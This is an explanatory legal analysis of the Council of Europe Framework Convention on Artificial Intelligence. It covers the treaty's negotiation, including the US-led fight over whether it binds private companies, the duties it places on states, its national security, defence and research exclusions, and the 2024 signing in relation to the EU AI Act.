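# Kenneth Propp on the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence

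## Kenneth Propp, his Lawfare article and the treaty it analyses

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the first binding international treaty on AI. States that join it undertake to keep the development and use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, all of which its full title names. Kenneth Propp, a former US State Department lawyer, writes about digital policy between the United States and Europe for Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security. Searches did not find his Lawfare article on the Convention, so its title, date and thesis are unconfirmed. The judgments of the treaty below are based on the Convention's text and on other writers.

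Propp has written in Lawfare about European AI law. In *The European Union Changes Course on Digital Legislation*, MacCarthy and Propp (2025) discuss the European Commission's "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to the EU's AI Act, its data protection regulation and other digital laws. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's summary, they consider the amendments modest but see them as a dramatic turn away from a decade of protective regulation. They attribute this turn mainly to European worries about innovation, and less to pressure from the Trump administration. They also doubt that the Commission has chosen the right way to achieve the digital sovereignty it wants. These views concern EU legislation and don't establish what Propp thinks of the Convention.

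Readers may want Propp's opinion of the treaty because of his career, of which the Atlantic Council's *Kenneth Propp* page has the fullest account. In the State Department's Office of the Legal Adviser, he worked on international criminal, trade and investment law, and he served as legal adviser to the US embassy in Germany. From 2011 to 2015 he was legal counselor at the US Mission to the European Union in Brussels, where he led the US government's engagement on privacy law and digital regulation and advised on trade negotiations with the EU. He later directed trade policy at a software industry association. He now teaches EU law at Georgetown and is a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, and at the Cross-Border Data Forum, a group concerned with government access to data held in other countries.

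Propp's background should make him a good judge of what American negotiators could accept and how a treaty text would fit with EU law. He has also long followed the transatlantic dispute over security and privacy. *Privacy Wars* (Propp, 2020) covers the fight over data transfers that followed Edward Snowden's disclosures of US surveillance. It was published about two weeks before the EU's highest court struck down the main transfer arrangement. His posts in Brussels and Berlin seem to have given him less exposure to the Strasbourg human rights system, from which the Convention comes.

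Lawfare's *Kenneth Propp* page mentions that he also advises companies on transatlantic digital policy, and the Atlantic Council adds that he "advises and advocates" on data trade, privacy and security regulation. Neither biography lists his clients. Technology companies have a direct stake in whether the Convention applies to them, which was the hardest dispute of the negotiations, and as a former US official, Propp may tend to see that dispute from Washington's side. His work and background are reasons to check his claims about companies and American motives against the treaty text, though they don't make his arguments wrong.

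### The Council of Europe and its treaties

The Council of Europe, based in Strasbourg, is older than the European Union and separate from it. Ten states founded it in 1949 to protect human rights and democracy. According to its overview of its AI work, it has 46 member states, including all 27 EU members. The other 19 include the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Turkey and Ukraine. The members' foreign ministers or their deputies take its decisions in the Committee of Ministers, while the Parliamentary Assembly, drawn from national parliaments, mostly advises.

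An EU regulation such as the AI Act applies directly to companies and public bodies in every EU country, and authorities can fine those who break it. The Council of Europe cannot pass laws like this, so it drafts treaties, and each state decides whether to join. The best known is the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950, under which people can take a member state to the European Court of Human Rights.

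States outside Europe can also join some of these treaties. The United States, an observer at the Council of Europe, ratified the Council's cybercrime convention in 2006. That precedent matters for the AI treaty because its drafters wanted members well beyond Europe. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, argues that understanding the Convention requires understanding this setting, because negotiating it as an international treaty within the Council of Europe affected how far it covers AI use by public authorities and private actors.

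A framework convention is a treaty that sets binding duties in general terms and lets each state that joins choose the laws or other measures to meet them. The Council of Europe had used the form before, in its 1995 convention on national minorities, and the United Nations used it for climate change in 1992. The form has fairly clear advantages for AI, since states with very different legal systems can accept the same general duty and the text does not go out of date with each new kind of model. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, counts this flexibility and the treaty's technological neutrality among its strengths. The drawback is that two states can both comply while giving people quite different protection.

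A government joins the treaty in two steps. It first signs, which announces its intention to join and, under general treaty law, obliges it to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. It then ratifies the treaty, giving formal consent, usually after a vote in parliament. The treaty's duties bind the government only once it has ratified and the treaty has entered into force. LexBlog explains that entry into force requires five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states, and occurs on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed.

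This can leave a long gap between signing and legal effect. A later Council of Europe leaflet lists 21 signatories, including every G7 member, and one ratification, by the European Union in May 2026. Because the EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, its ratification counts towards the five required but not towards the three that must come from member states. On those figures, the Convention still needed four more ratifications, including at least three from member states.

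### From the preparatory committee to adoption

Work began in 2019, when the Committee of Ministers set up an Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible and what it might contain. According to the Council of Europe's chronology (2024), CAHAI completed its mandate on 3 December 2021 with a paper on the "possible elements" of such a framework. CAHAI did not negotiate a treaty itself, but produced material that others could use to draft one.

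A new body, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), drafted the treaty. It first met in April 2022. *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (Rotenberg, 2025) is a useful account of the process from 2019 onwards because Marc Rotenberg, who runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy and research group, was a member of both committees. However, it wrongly dates the adoption to September 2024, when the treaty opened for signature.

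The CAI published several drafts during the negotiations, so outsiders could follow the changes. *Legally-binding international treaty on AI* (2024), by the law firm Freshfields, described a revised draft to the firm's clients at the end of January 2024. The negotiators were then still considering competing versions of the clause on scope, including how far it would cover private companies. They settled the text at their tenth plenary session, from 11 to 14 March 2024.

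Crowell & Moring's *Council of Europe's First Legally Binding International Treaty on AI* (2024) lists 46 member states, 11 non-members, 68 observers and several international bodies as participants in the negotiations. The European Union also negotiated. Seven of the non-members were from the Americas: the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Uruguay and Argentina. The other four were Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. The 68 observers came from civil society, universities and industry, and are distinct from observer states, which are governments. An observer state such as the United States has no vote in Council of Europe committees, but it can decline to sign. A treaty intended to have global reach would have mattered much less without the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based. American influence on the text probably owes more to this than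 to any formal right.

After the March session, the Committee of Ministers sent the draft to the Parliamentary Assembly, and on 26 March it forwarded a draft explanatory report, the article-by-article commentary that accompanies Council of Europe treaties. The Committee of Ministers adopted the Convention on 17 May 2024. In its announcement, the Council of Europe stressed that the treaty covers the whole lifecycle of an AI system, from design to decommissioning, and that countries outside Europe may join. The Convention opened for signature by the states that negotiated it in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Other states need an invitation, which can be issued only once the treaty is in force and if all its parties agree.

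### What the Convention requires

The Convention places duties on states, and binds companies and ministries only through the measures their governments take to carry it out. Each party must "adopt or maintain" suitable measures, so a state whose existing law is sufficient need not pass anything new. The measures may vary with the severity and probability of harm, and in this sense the Convention takes a risk-based approach. How far the duties cover the activities of private companies depends partly on a choice each party makes, and activities that protect national security are largely outside the Convention's scope.

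Its definition of an AI system is broad: a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This takes in a chatbot as well as a program that scores benefit claims. Two general obligations come first. Parties must see that AI activities respect the human rights duties they already have, and they must seek to keep AI from undermining democratic institutions, including the independence of the courts and people's ability to form opinions freely. Seven principles follow, which the draft sent to the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2024) sets out one to an article:

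- Human dignity and individual autonomy.
- Transparency and oversight, which includes ways of identifying content that AI has generated.
- Accountability and responsibility for harm to human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
- Equality and non-discrimination, with a further duty to work against existing inequalities.
- Privacy and the protection of personal data.
- Reliability, which may involve standards for quality and security.
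- Safe innovation, meaning controlled settings where developers can test systems under an authority's supervision.

These articles are short. The one on reliability, for instance, requires a party to take measures "as appropriate" to promote it, and sets no error rate or test. Such wording could allow a government to do very little.

The provisions on remedies are more concrete. Where an AI system can significantly affect human rights, the party must ensure that relevant information about it is documented and given to the authorised bodies and, where appropriate, to the people affected. If a public agency uses such a system to help decide who receives housing support, the information must be enough for a rejected applicant to contest the decision and, in suitable cases, the use of the system. The applicant must also have an effective way to complain to a competent authority. A separate article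 covers procedural safeguards and adds that, as the context requires, people should be told that they are dealing with an AI system and not a human.

Because remedies come after the harm, the Convention also requires parties to have measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and mitigating risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The assessment covers a system's context and intended use, the severity and likelihood of its effects, and, where appropriate, the views of the people whose rights are at stake. It is repeated, with monitoring and documentation, and where appropriate includes testing before first use and again after a significant change. In November 2024 the CAI adopted a non-binding method for such assessments, called HUDERIA.

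The same article deals with prohibitions. Each party must assess whether some uses of AI call for a ban, but it does so by its own standards, and the Convention itself does not prohibit any use. The treaty summary in Columbia Business School's *CITI Seminar on Global Digital Governance* (2024) correctly presents bans or moratoria as a possibility.

Each party to the treaty must report to a Conference of the Parties, made up of representatives of all the states and organisations that have joined, within two years of joining and periodically after that. The Conference can recommend how to interpret and apply the treaty, consider amendments, hold public hearings and help parties settle disputes amicably. Each party must also have at least one domestic body with the powers and resources to oversee compliance independently. If two parties disagree about what the treaty means, they negotiate or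 use another peaceful means of their choice. A party can leave on about three months' notice.

The AI Convention has no court of its own, and the European Court of Human Rights does not rule on it. People in Council of Europe states can still bring AI cases to that court under the older European Convention on Human Rights. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), for example, the court found that the Russian authorities had violated a peaceful protester's rights when they used facial recognition to find and arrest him. People in the United States, Canada or Japan have no access to that court, so they would depend on domestic law and authorities.

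When the first states signed the treaty, Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* reported complaints about the lack of enforcement. The Global Public Policy Institute (2026), a Berlin think tank, still found no clearly defined mechanism for independent monitoring or review of what states do. The criticism seems fair, and the treaty's status as a framework convention does not fully excuse the gap. The 1995 convention on national minorities is also a framework convention, yet it has a standing committee of independent experts that examines each state's reports. The AI Convention leaves the format and process of reporting to the Conference of the Parties, so its members could build something similar, but the Conference cannot start work until the treaty enters into force.

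## Private companies: what the United States asked for and what the treaty says

The United States wanted the Convention to cover governments but not private companies that build or use AI for their own business, while the European Commission wanted it to cover both. Propp's view of the American role in this dispute is unknown, but the drafts and the accounts of people who followed the talks show fairly well what each side asked for and got.

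### How a state without a vote shaped the text

The United States had no vote, but observer states may take part in the drafting, as Hickok and Shattuck note in *Time for An International Treaty on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). American delegates could therefore propose wording and object to others' proposals. In principle the members could have overruled them, but the Committee of Ministers adopts treaties by a two-thirds majority of the votes cast. If all 46 members voted, the EU's 27 governments would have needed at least four others. The United Kingdom, a voting member, sided with the United States.

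Washington's main leverage was that it could refuse to sign. According to the National Law Review's *Heavyweight Fight, Did the US or EU KO the AI Treaty?*, European countries wanted US support but were wary of wording that would let Washington exempt American companies. The more the treaty required of companies, the less likely the United States was to sign. Javadi, in *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us about global AI*, attributes the EU's compromise to the risk of an American withdrawal. Hoxtell finds that the European Commission and the United States dominated the talks.

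It was doubtful from the start how much the Europeans would get in return. In March 2024, just after negotiations ended, the Global Governance Institute questioned in *The Council of Europe's draft AI Treaty* (2024) whether the US Senate would ever ratify the treaty. Ratification needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. But the softer clause on companies applies to every party whether or not the United States joins. The best defence of the bargain is probably that other countries' signatures were also at stake. Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom wanted the same limit, and a treaty without any of them would have been largely a continental European one.

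Domestic law helps explain the American position. Javadi compares it with President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which dealt with federal agencies. The comparison is slightly inexact, because the order also required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. A president can instruct agencies, but general duties for companies normally need an act of Congress, and Congress had passed no general AI law. A treaty limited to public bodies would therefore have required little that the administration could not deliver by itself.

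### From the zero draft to the March compromise

The revised zero draft, which the CAI published in early 2023 as a basis for negotiation, applied to the design, development and use of AI systems by both public and private actors. By June 2023 the United States and its allies were pushing to exclude private companies. In the view of Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down international* (2023), this might leave the treaty "not worth the paper it is written on". The EU had its own reason to resist, as it hoped the treaty would serve as an international benchmark for the AI rules it was then writing.

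The American negotiators also proposed an opt-in model, under which the treaty would cover a country's companies only if its government chose to include them. The Commission, which negotiated for the EU's member states, wanted companies covered by default and would accept at most an opt-out. The table below compares how each design treats companies acting on their own behalf, with the final text in the last row.

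| Design | If a government makes no choice | What a government may choose |
|---|---|---|
| Public bodies only | Companies are outside the treaty | Nothing under the treaty, though it can regulate companies at home |
| Opt-in | Companies are outside the treaty | To bring them in |
| Opt-out | Companies are inside the treaty | To take them out |
| Final text | The government must still address the risks companies create, and owes a declaration | To apply the treaty's main duties to companies, or to take "other appropriate measures" |

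The choice between an opt-in and an opt-out matters politically, even though a government can reach the same result under either. Under an opt-out, the United States would have had to announce that it was exempting its companies from a human rights treaty, whereas under an opt-in it could have stayed silent. Governments with no strong view would probably have accepted the default, which would have covered their companies under an opt-out but not under an opt-in.

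Companies were also a sensitive subject in the preamble. One of three alternative wordings in the Council of Europe's *Convention on AI and human rights (draft July 2023)* (2023) condemned states that use AI for repression, "often by leveraging private sector tools". The adopted preamble still opposes repressive uses of AI but doesn't mention the private sector's part in them. A preamble creates no duties, so the omission has little practical effect, but it fits the direction the talks were taking.

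The December 2023 draft, which followed the second reading, left the scope clause unsettled, and negotiators failed to settle it at the plenary of 23 to 26 January 2024. *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024), by the law firm Akin Gump, describes a stalemate over a US-led effort to limit the obligations to public bodies, in which the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies. The National Law Review instead describes the US proposal at that point as an opt-in. The two accounts are closer than they seem, because an opt-in treaty also covers only public bodies until a government decides otherwise.

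The Council of Europe's March deadline left the negotiators less than two months. Their compromise mentions both the public and private sectors but treats them differently. Columbia Business School attributes the absence of uniform binding rules for companies to "the insistence of the United States and like-minded governments", and describes the result as a choice between opting in and self-regulation. This is a fair account of who won on the main duties, but it leaves out a general obligation that the Europeans secured, which a pure opt-in would not have contained.

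### Article 3(1), step by step

Article 3(1) limits the treaty to activities in the lifecycle of AI systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A bank's system for scoring borrowers would be covered, but a program that schedules factory repairs normally would not. The article then divides the covered activities by who carries them out.

Under subparagraph (a), each party must apply the Convention to public authorities and to private actors acting on their behalf. According to the explanatory report, these private actors include companies that work under a contract with a public authority or provide public services. If a city pays a company to run a system that flags suspected benefit fraud, the Convention covers the company's work as it would cover the city's own.

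Whether (a) or (b) applies depends on the role in which a company acts. If a company runs face recognition for both the police and a chain of shops, only the police work comes under (a). General-purpose models are a harder case. A developer that trains a model for the open market is not acting for any government, even if a ministry later buys access. The ministry's use would come under (a), but the training seems to belong under (b), along with most of what the leading AI companies do.

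Subparagraph (b) deals with all other private activity. Marcu (2024), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, a short guide from the Future of Privacy Forum, counts two requirements for the private sector. In the treaty text they are a duty to act and a duty to declare how. Each party "shall address risks and impacts" from private actors' AI activities in a way that conforms with the Convention's object and purpose. It must also file a declaration with the Council of Europe's Secretary General, either when it signs or when it ratifies, that specifies which of two methods it will use:

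- It applies the principles and obligations in Chapters II to VI to private actors. These chapters contain the general obligations, the seven principles, the remedies, the risk assessments and some rules on implementation.
- It takes "other appropriate measures" to fulfil the duty to address risks and impacts.

If a health insurer uses AI to reject claims, for example, a country that chooses Chapters II to VI must have measures for assessing the system's risks. Where the system significantly affects human rights, the government must also make sure that patients have enough documentation to contest a decision and an effective way to complain. A country that chooses other measures might rely on its existing insurance law, a regulator's guidance or a code of conduct that insurers write for themselves. Patients may be equally well protected there, but the Convention does not guarantee it.

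The second country still has obligations. The draft that went to the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe contains several provisions that limit its freedom:

- The duty to address risks applies to it in full. The explanatory report adds that merely acknowledging risks is not enough and that a party must adopt or maintain measures, although these can be administrative or voluntary.
- It may not use the clause to cut back human rights obligations it has under other treaties.
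- Its reports to the Conference of the Parties must explain what it has done under (b) as well as under (a).
- It cannot exclude (b) by a reservation, the usual device for joining a treaty without accepting one of its clauses. The Convention permits only one reservation, which lets a federal state take on duties in line with the division of powers between its central government and its constituent states.

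The rule against reducing other obligations is likely to matter more in Europe than in the United States. The European Court of Human Rights has long held that governments must sometimes protect people from harm by private parties. A European government that ignored dangerous corporate uses of AI might therefore already be violating the European Convention on Human Rights. The United States is not part of that system and has generally taken a narrower view of what human rights treaties require it to do about private conduct.

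A party can change its declaration at any time. According to the explanatory report, countries that choose other measures are expected to develop their approach as their regulation of companies evolves. But the clause does not prevent a government that applies Chapters II to VI from switching to other measures, for instance after an election.

### Industry, civil society and the Parliamentary Assembly

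During the January 2024 plenary, American technology associations wrote to Secretary of State Antony Blinken, urging him not to endorse binding requirements for the private sector. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), the Chamber of Progress and the Developers Alliance were among the signatories of the letter, *Council of Europe AI Treaty Letter* (2024), dated 24 January. SIIA announced it as a response to a letter from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which had asked the US government to oppose exemptions for companies.

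The associations objected mainly that the United States would surrender regulatory authority to an unelected European body and so weaken its lead in AI. They cited the EU's Digital Markets Act, a law on the largest online platforms, as a warning. They said it burdens American companies that invest over $60 billion a year in research and development but spares foreign competitors.

This comparison is weak. The Digital Markets Act is an EU law that the Commission enforces directly against companies, and the Council of Europe has no such power. If the Convention had covered companies in full, American legislators and agencies would still have written the actual rules. The Digital Markets Act also doesn't apply only to American companies. The Commission designated ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, in September 2023.

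The associations had a better point about timing. American lawmakers were still debating how to regulate AI, and a treaty with full duties for companies would have pressured them toward a particular approach. The need for Senate consent partly answers this objection.

Civil society groups wanted the treaty to cover private companies, where they saw most of AI's harm. As the final negotiating session was ending, Hickok and Shattuck wrote that the dangers are clearest in the private sector, citing evidence from healthcare, credit, insurance and employment. Hickok has worked with the Center for AI and Digital Policy, so the article came from one side of the campaign, but the observation is hard to dispute. In many countries private companies decide who gets a loan or an insurance policy, and a treaty confined to public bodies would not cover those decisions. Global Partners Digital, a human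 rights organisation that took part in the plenaries, had also pressed for the treaty to cover both sectors equally.

These groups did not reject the result outright. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) was "disappointed" that the text did not fully reach the private systems with the greatest impact, but recognised that the outcome was significant. When it announced the adoption, the Council of Europe defended the two methods of compliance as necessary because legal systems differ around the world. That explains why governments need some freedom in how they regulate companies, but not why they need less freedom for public bodies, whose legal position also differs from country to country. The threats made in January not to sign explain the difference much better.

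The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe could not rewrite the text, so its committee concentrated on the declarations. In its report on the draft, the committee regretted that the Convention did not cover public and private actors equally. It proposed strongly urging all member states to recognise, when they ratify, that the principles and obligations apply fully to private actors. If they all did so, the American compromise would have little effect within Europe. But such a call does not bind governments, and it is addressed only to member states, so it does nothing about companies in the United States, Canada or Japan.

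### A duty or an exit

Readers disagree about how much subparagraph (b) requires. The Council of Europe says the treaty covers both the public and private sectors. ASIL, the American Society of International Law, says it applies "primarily" to public authorities and leaves signatories discretion over private actors. Hoxtell goes further and expects "exemptions of most private sector activities" to limit the treaty's effectiveness.

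Legally, "exemptions" is too strong, because a government that did nothing about the risks that companies create would breach the Convention. Hoxtell's concern is more persuasive as a prediction of what governments will do. In CircleID's *The world's first treaty on AI* (2024), Global Partners Digital notes that "other appropriate measures" could include non-binding codes or self-regulation. The explanatory report supports that reading because it accepts voluntary measures. A government could claim to have addressed the risks by pointing to a code that its largest companies had drafted. Other parties could question this at the Conference of the Parties, but no court or expert body would decide whether the code was good enough.

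The clause is best read as a real duty that requires very little. Governments must take some action and account for their approach, which is more than the United States originally wanted, but they don't have to impose any enforceable rule on companies acting on their own behalf. How much of the private sector the Convention will cover therefore depends largely on the declarations, and Hoxtell's "most" could be accurate for only some parties.

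Stoyanova, a legal scholar at Lund University, argues that the Convention's principles can also guide the interpretation and development of human rights standards. On this view, a court deciding whether a government had done enough about a harmful commercial system could use the principles on transparency or non-discrimination to work out what existing human rights law requires. The principles could then have some influence over private activity even in a country that chose other measures. This would take years of litigation and is most plausible in countries under the European Court of Human Rights.

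## National security, defence and research: what the treaty leaves out

Governments that join the Convention must do at least something about the risks private companies create. Article 3 requires less of them, or nothing, for protecting national security, national defence, and research on AI systems not yet in use. Propp's opinion of these exclusions is unconfirmed, as is the rest of his argument about the treaty. Critics have concentrated on national security, where governments may use AI to watch people who never find out.

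### "Need not apply" and "does not apply"

Under Article 3(2), a party "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". The exemption comes with the "understanding" that the party carries out these activities consistently with applicable international law, including human rights law, and with respect for its democratic institutions and processes.

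The clause lets each government exempt its intelligence services or hold them to some or all of the Convention's rules. The treaty requires a declaration about private companies but not about national security, so other governments may not learn that a party is relying on the exemption.

The Convention gives parties no choice about defence. Under Article 3(4), defence matters "do not fall within the scope" of the treaty, and the exclusion comes with no understanding about human rights. A government can apply the same rules to its armed forces under its own law, but doing so would not implement the Convention. The negotiators conceded little here, because the organisation's Statute of 1949 already keeps national defence out of its work. The Council of Europe's (2024) explanatory report traces the wording to that Statute and adds that military uses of AI remain subject to international law,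 including the laws of war.

The European Commission's (2025) proposal that the EU conclude the treaty describes national security activities as "excluded from the scope", which is strictly true only of defence. The Convention defines neither term, and the distinction could matter for agencies that do both kinds of work. France's foreign intelligence service, for instance, answers to the minister of the armed forces. If France classed one of the service's operations as defence, even the understanding about human rights would no longer apply.

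It is also unclear how much the understanding adds. If it is a condition, a government whose secret surveillance violated human rights law would lose the exemption, and the Convention's rules on documentation, complaints and risk assessment would apply to that surveillance. If it is only a reminder, the government would have broken another treaty but not this one. "With the understanding that" is weaker than "provided that", which favours the second reading. However, the explanatory report states that security activities that interfere with human rights "must" have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right and, where a state's existing obligations demand it, be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society.

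Those tests appear in the commentary, which states that it is not an authoritative interpretation, and not in Article 3(2) itself. They also depend on the obligations a state has already accepted elsewhere, so the clause adds least where those obligations are weakest. The reference to democracy concerns only the party's own institutions. If one country's intelligence service used AI to manipulate another country's election, it would not obviously violate that provision, though it might violate the general ban on intervening in other states' affairs.

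### Research before release

The research exclusion in Article 3(3) depends on the facts, not on a government's choice. The Convention "shall not apply" to research and development on AI systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing or similar activities could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A laboratory testing a face-matching program on volunteers would normally be outside the treaty, but the exclusion would no longer apply if it tested the program on passers-by in a railway station.

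The articles on safe innovation and on the exchange of information between parties about AI's risks and benefits still apply to research. The exclusion is also partly temporary because, according to the explanatory report, systems that become available for use should in principle comply with the Convention, "including in regard to their design and development". A developer that ignored discrimination while building a hiring tool could not rely on the research clause once employers were using it.

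It is unclear whether collecting training data is an activity "similar" to testing. A company may collect millions of photographs to train a system long before it tests anything, and this affects the privacy of the people in them. Data protection law will often cover the photographs anyway, at least in Europe. It is also unclear whether the treaty covers a company whose own staff use a model that it has not released.

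### One face recognition system, several uses

Suppose a government buys a commercial system that compares faces from airport cameras with stored photographs. Several agencies want to use it, and the supplier continues to develop new versions. The Convention's application depends on what each of them does with it:

| Use | Position under the Convention |
|---|---|
| Border officers match passengers to their passports | It applies, as to any activity of a public authority |
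| Police search for a fraud suspect | It applies, because this is ordinary law enforcement |
| Intelligence officers follow a suspected foreign spy | The government need not apply it, but must still respect other international law |
| Soldiers identify people at a military checkpoint | It does not apply, because this is national defence |
| The supplier tests a prototype on volunteers | It does not apply if the test cannot interfere with rights |
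| The supplier tests a prototype on passengers | The research exclusion does not help, and the rules for companies apply |

The agency's name therefore doesn't determine whether an activity is exempt, and neither does the fact that spies use the same software. The explanatory report applies the national security exemption only "if and insofar" as the activity relates to national security, and keeps other uses of a dual-use system inside the Convention. The Federmann Cyber Security Center's *The Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* concludes that police face recognition and courts' use of AI to predict reoffending would "probably" be covered. That caution is sensible, because the explanatory report keeps investigations of "threats to public security" inside the treaty only while national security is not at stake, and a terrorism case can easily involve both.

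The government initially decides whether a use of AI counts as national security, and the Convention doesn't require anyone else to approve that decision. This could matter greatly in border control, because Poland and Finland have both treated arrivals across their eastern borders as a security threat organised by Belarus or Russia. If a government classed its whole border watch list as national security, a traveller whom the AI system wrongly matched to the list could lose the Convention's protection. A national court might reject the classification. Other parties to the Convention could question it at the Conference of the Parties or in negotiations, but they could not overrule it.

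If the use counts as national security, the government has no duty under the Convention to assess the system's risks, document how it works or give the traveller a way to complain. The explanatory report applies the exemption "regardless of the type of entities" involved, so a contractor that runs the cameras for the intelligence service is also exempt for that work.

In a Council of Europe member state, the European Convention on Human Rights still protects the traveller. Its article on privacy allows interference for national security only if the interference has a legal basis and is necessary in a democratic society. The European Court of Human Rights applies this test to intelligence agencies. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), a case that began after Snowden's disclosures, it accepted that Britain could intercept communications in bulk but found a violation of the right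 to privacy, partly because no independent body authorised the warrants. In some circumstances, the court hears challenges to secret surveillance from people who cannot prove they were targets.

The United States is not a party to that convention. It has ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main United Nations treaty in this field, which also protects privacy. But it declared on ratification that the covenant's substantive articles do not by themselves create rights enforceable in American courts, and it has long maintained that the covenant does not bind it outside its own territory. A traveller at an American airport would rely mostly on the US Constitution and federal statutes, while a foreigner whom an American agency identified from a camera abroad would have much less legal protection.

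### Is the exemption too broad?

Before the text was final, civil society groups mainly argued that a convention meant to protect the same rights as existing human rights treaties had no reason to exempt security activities entirely. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, or ECNL (2023), pointed out that those treaties already deal with national security by letting governments restrict rights when the restriction has a clear legal basis and is necessary and proportionate. A government can therefore protect secrets or follow a suspect while still bound by the treaty.

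The adopted text did not satisfy these critics. In *Council of Europe approves AI Convention, but not many reasons to celebrate* (2024), published by the digital rights network EDRi, ECNL objected that states may exclude "all AI systems" that serve national security. The clause exempts activities rather than systems, as the airport example shows, but a government could still exclude everything its intelligence services do.

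Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls Article 3(2) a "blanket exemption", but quotes it as referring to "national interests" where the treaty has "national security interests". This makes the exemption look much wider than it is. A government could not use it to protect its car industry, for example. "Blanket" is fair in that a government doesn't have to show that leaving out a particular national security activity is necessary.

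The complaint that each state judges its own case is accurate in practice, because the Convention provides no court to decide whether an activity really relates to national security. It is less accurate as a matter of law. Some treaties expressly leave the judgement to the state. The main world trade agreement on goods, for example, permits action that a country "considers necessary" for its essential security interests. Article 3(2) has no such words, so whether an activity relates to national security is in principle an objective question.

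Defenders of the clause reply that governments would not have joined without it. The Global Public Policy Institute accepts that the compromise was "politically necessary" for broad participation, but objects that it leaves gaps around some of the uses that most affect people's rights. Hoxtell, lead author of the institute's longer study, expects the exemption to limit the treaty's effectiveness. GZERO Media's *Europe adopts first “binding” treaty on AI* lists the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel among the early signatories. All three have large intelligence services, which is consistent with the defenders' claim but does not prove it. The threats made in January 2024 not to sign were about private companies.

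Governments have accepted human rights treaties that cover security work, including the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds every Council of Europe member. In 2018 the Council also adopted amendments that bring national security under its data protection convention, with limited exceptions that must be necessary and proportionate. The AI negotiators could have taken the same approach. But seven years later the amendments had still not entered into force because too few states had ratified them, which gives some support to those who feared that a stricter AI treaty would attract few members.

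The other argument for the exclusion is that existing human rights law already covers the gap. This is about half right for European states. A court can find a surveillance system unlawful under the European Convention on Human Rights, but usually years after the government has begun using it. The first complaint in *Big Brother Watch*, for example, dated from 2013. Without the exclusion, the AI Convention would have required governments to assess the risks and keep records from the start, and it is hard for a court to make up for the lack of those safeguards afterwards. The argument is weaker still for the United States, because fewer people can take a complaint to an international body.

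### The EU's own exclusion

While the treaty talks were under way, EU governments were securing a similar exclusion in their own law, so Washington did not impose the exemption on Europe. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act exempted only systems for exclusively military purposes. In December 2022 the member states' governments, meeting in the Council of the EU, added defence and national security. The European Parliament's version did not include these additions, but the final Act did.

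Campaigners noticed the parallel at the time. ECNL's *Potential loopholes in new European legislation* (2023), written with the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, warned that exclusions in both texts would leave "a huge regulatory gap". In ARTICLE 19's *Open letter to Council of Europe AI Convention negotiators*, a coalition of civil society groups urged the negotiators to reject blanket exemptions for national security. ARTICLE 19's introduction to the letter compared the planned clause with the one in the AI Act.

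EU governments also had a constitutional reason to insist on the national security exemption. Under the EU's founding treaties, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. A Convention that imposed full duties on intelligence services would have bound these governments internationally in a field they had kept out of EU control.

The AI Act excludes systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", a stricter test than the Convention's "related to". But the Act's exclusion, unlike the Convention's, has no understanding about human rights attached to it. The EU's Court of Justice can also review EU governments' claims of national security. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it held that France and Belgium could not escape EU privacy law merely by invoking national security when they ordered telecoms companies to retain customers'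 data.

In the airport example, the AI Act would not cover a system that the government bought only for its intelligence service, and the government could leave it outside the Convention too. If the supplier sold the same product to the border agency and the police, the product would have to meet the Act's requirements for those uses. The intelligence service might then benefit from better testing, but the Act would still not govern whom the service searched for or what it did with a match.

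## The 2024 signing and the EU AI Act: what the European Union and the United States took on

MacCarthy and Propp's commentary on proposed changes to the AI Act is relevant to the Convention because the EU has formally declared that it will apply the Convention to private companies through that Act. The United States has filed no declaration, and its signature commits it to very little.

### Who signed, and when

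Nine states and the European Union signed the Convention in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Seven of the states belong to the Council of Europe: Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Moldova, Norway, San Marino and the United Kingdom. The other two were Israel and the United States.

JURIST's *Council of Europe opens world’s first global AI treaty for signature* (2024) lists 57 states as negotiators, but 48 of them, including France and Germany, did not sign that day. No EU country has since signed for itself. Some reports described a much larger group of signatories. ETCentric's *U.S. and Europe Sign the First Legally Binding Global AI Treaty*, for example, attributes the signing to "the countries that negotiated it", including EU members.

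The mistake is understandable, because the EU signed partly in place of its member states. When the EU concludes an international agreement, EU law makes it binding on both the member states and the EU's own institutions. The EU also considered that it alone had the power to sign, because the Convention covers much of the same subject matter as the AI Act and member states may not make separate international commitments that could affect common EU rules. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) recommended signing on 26 June 2024, thirteen days after the date of the Act.

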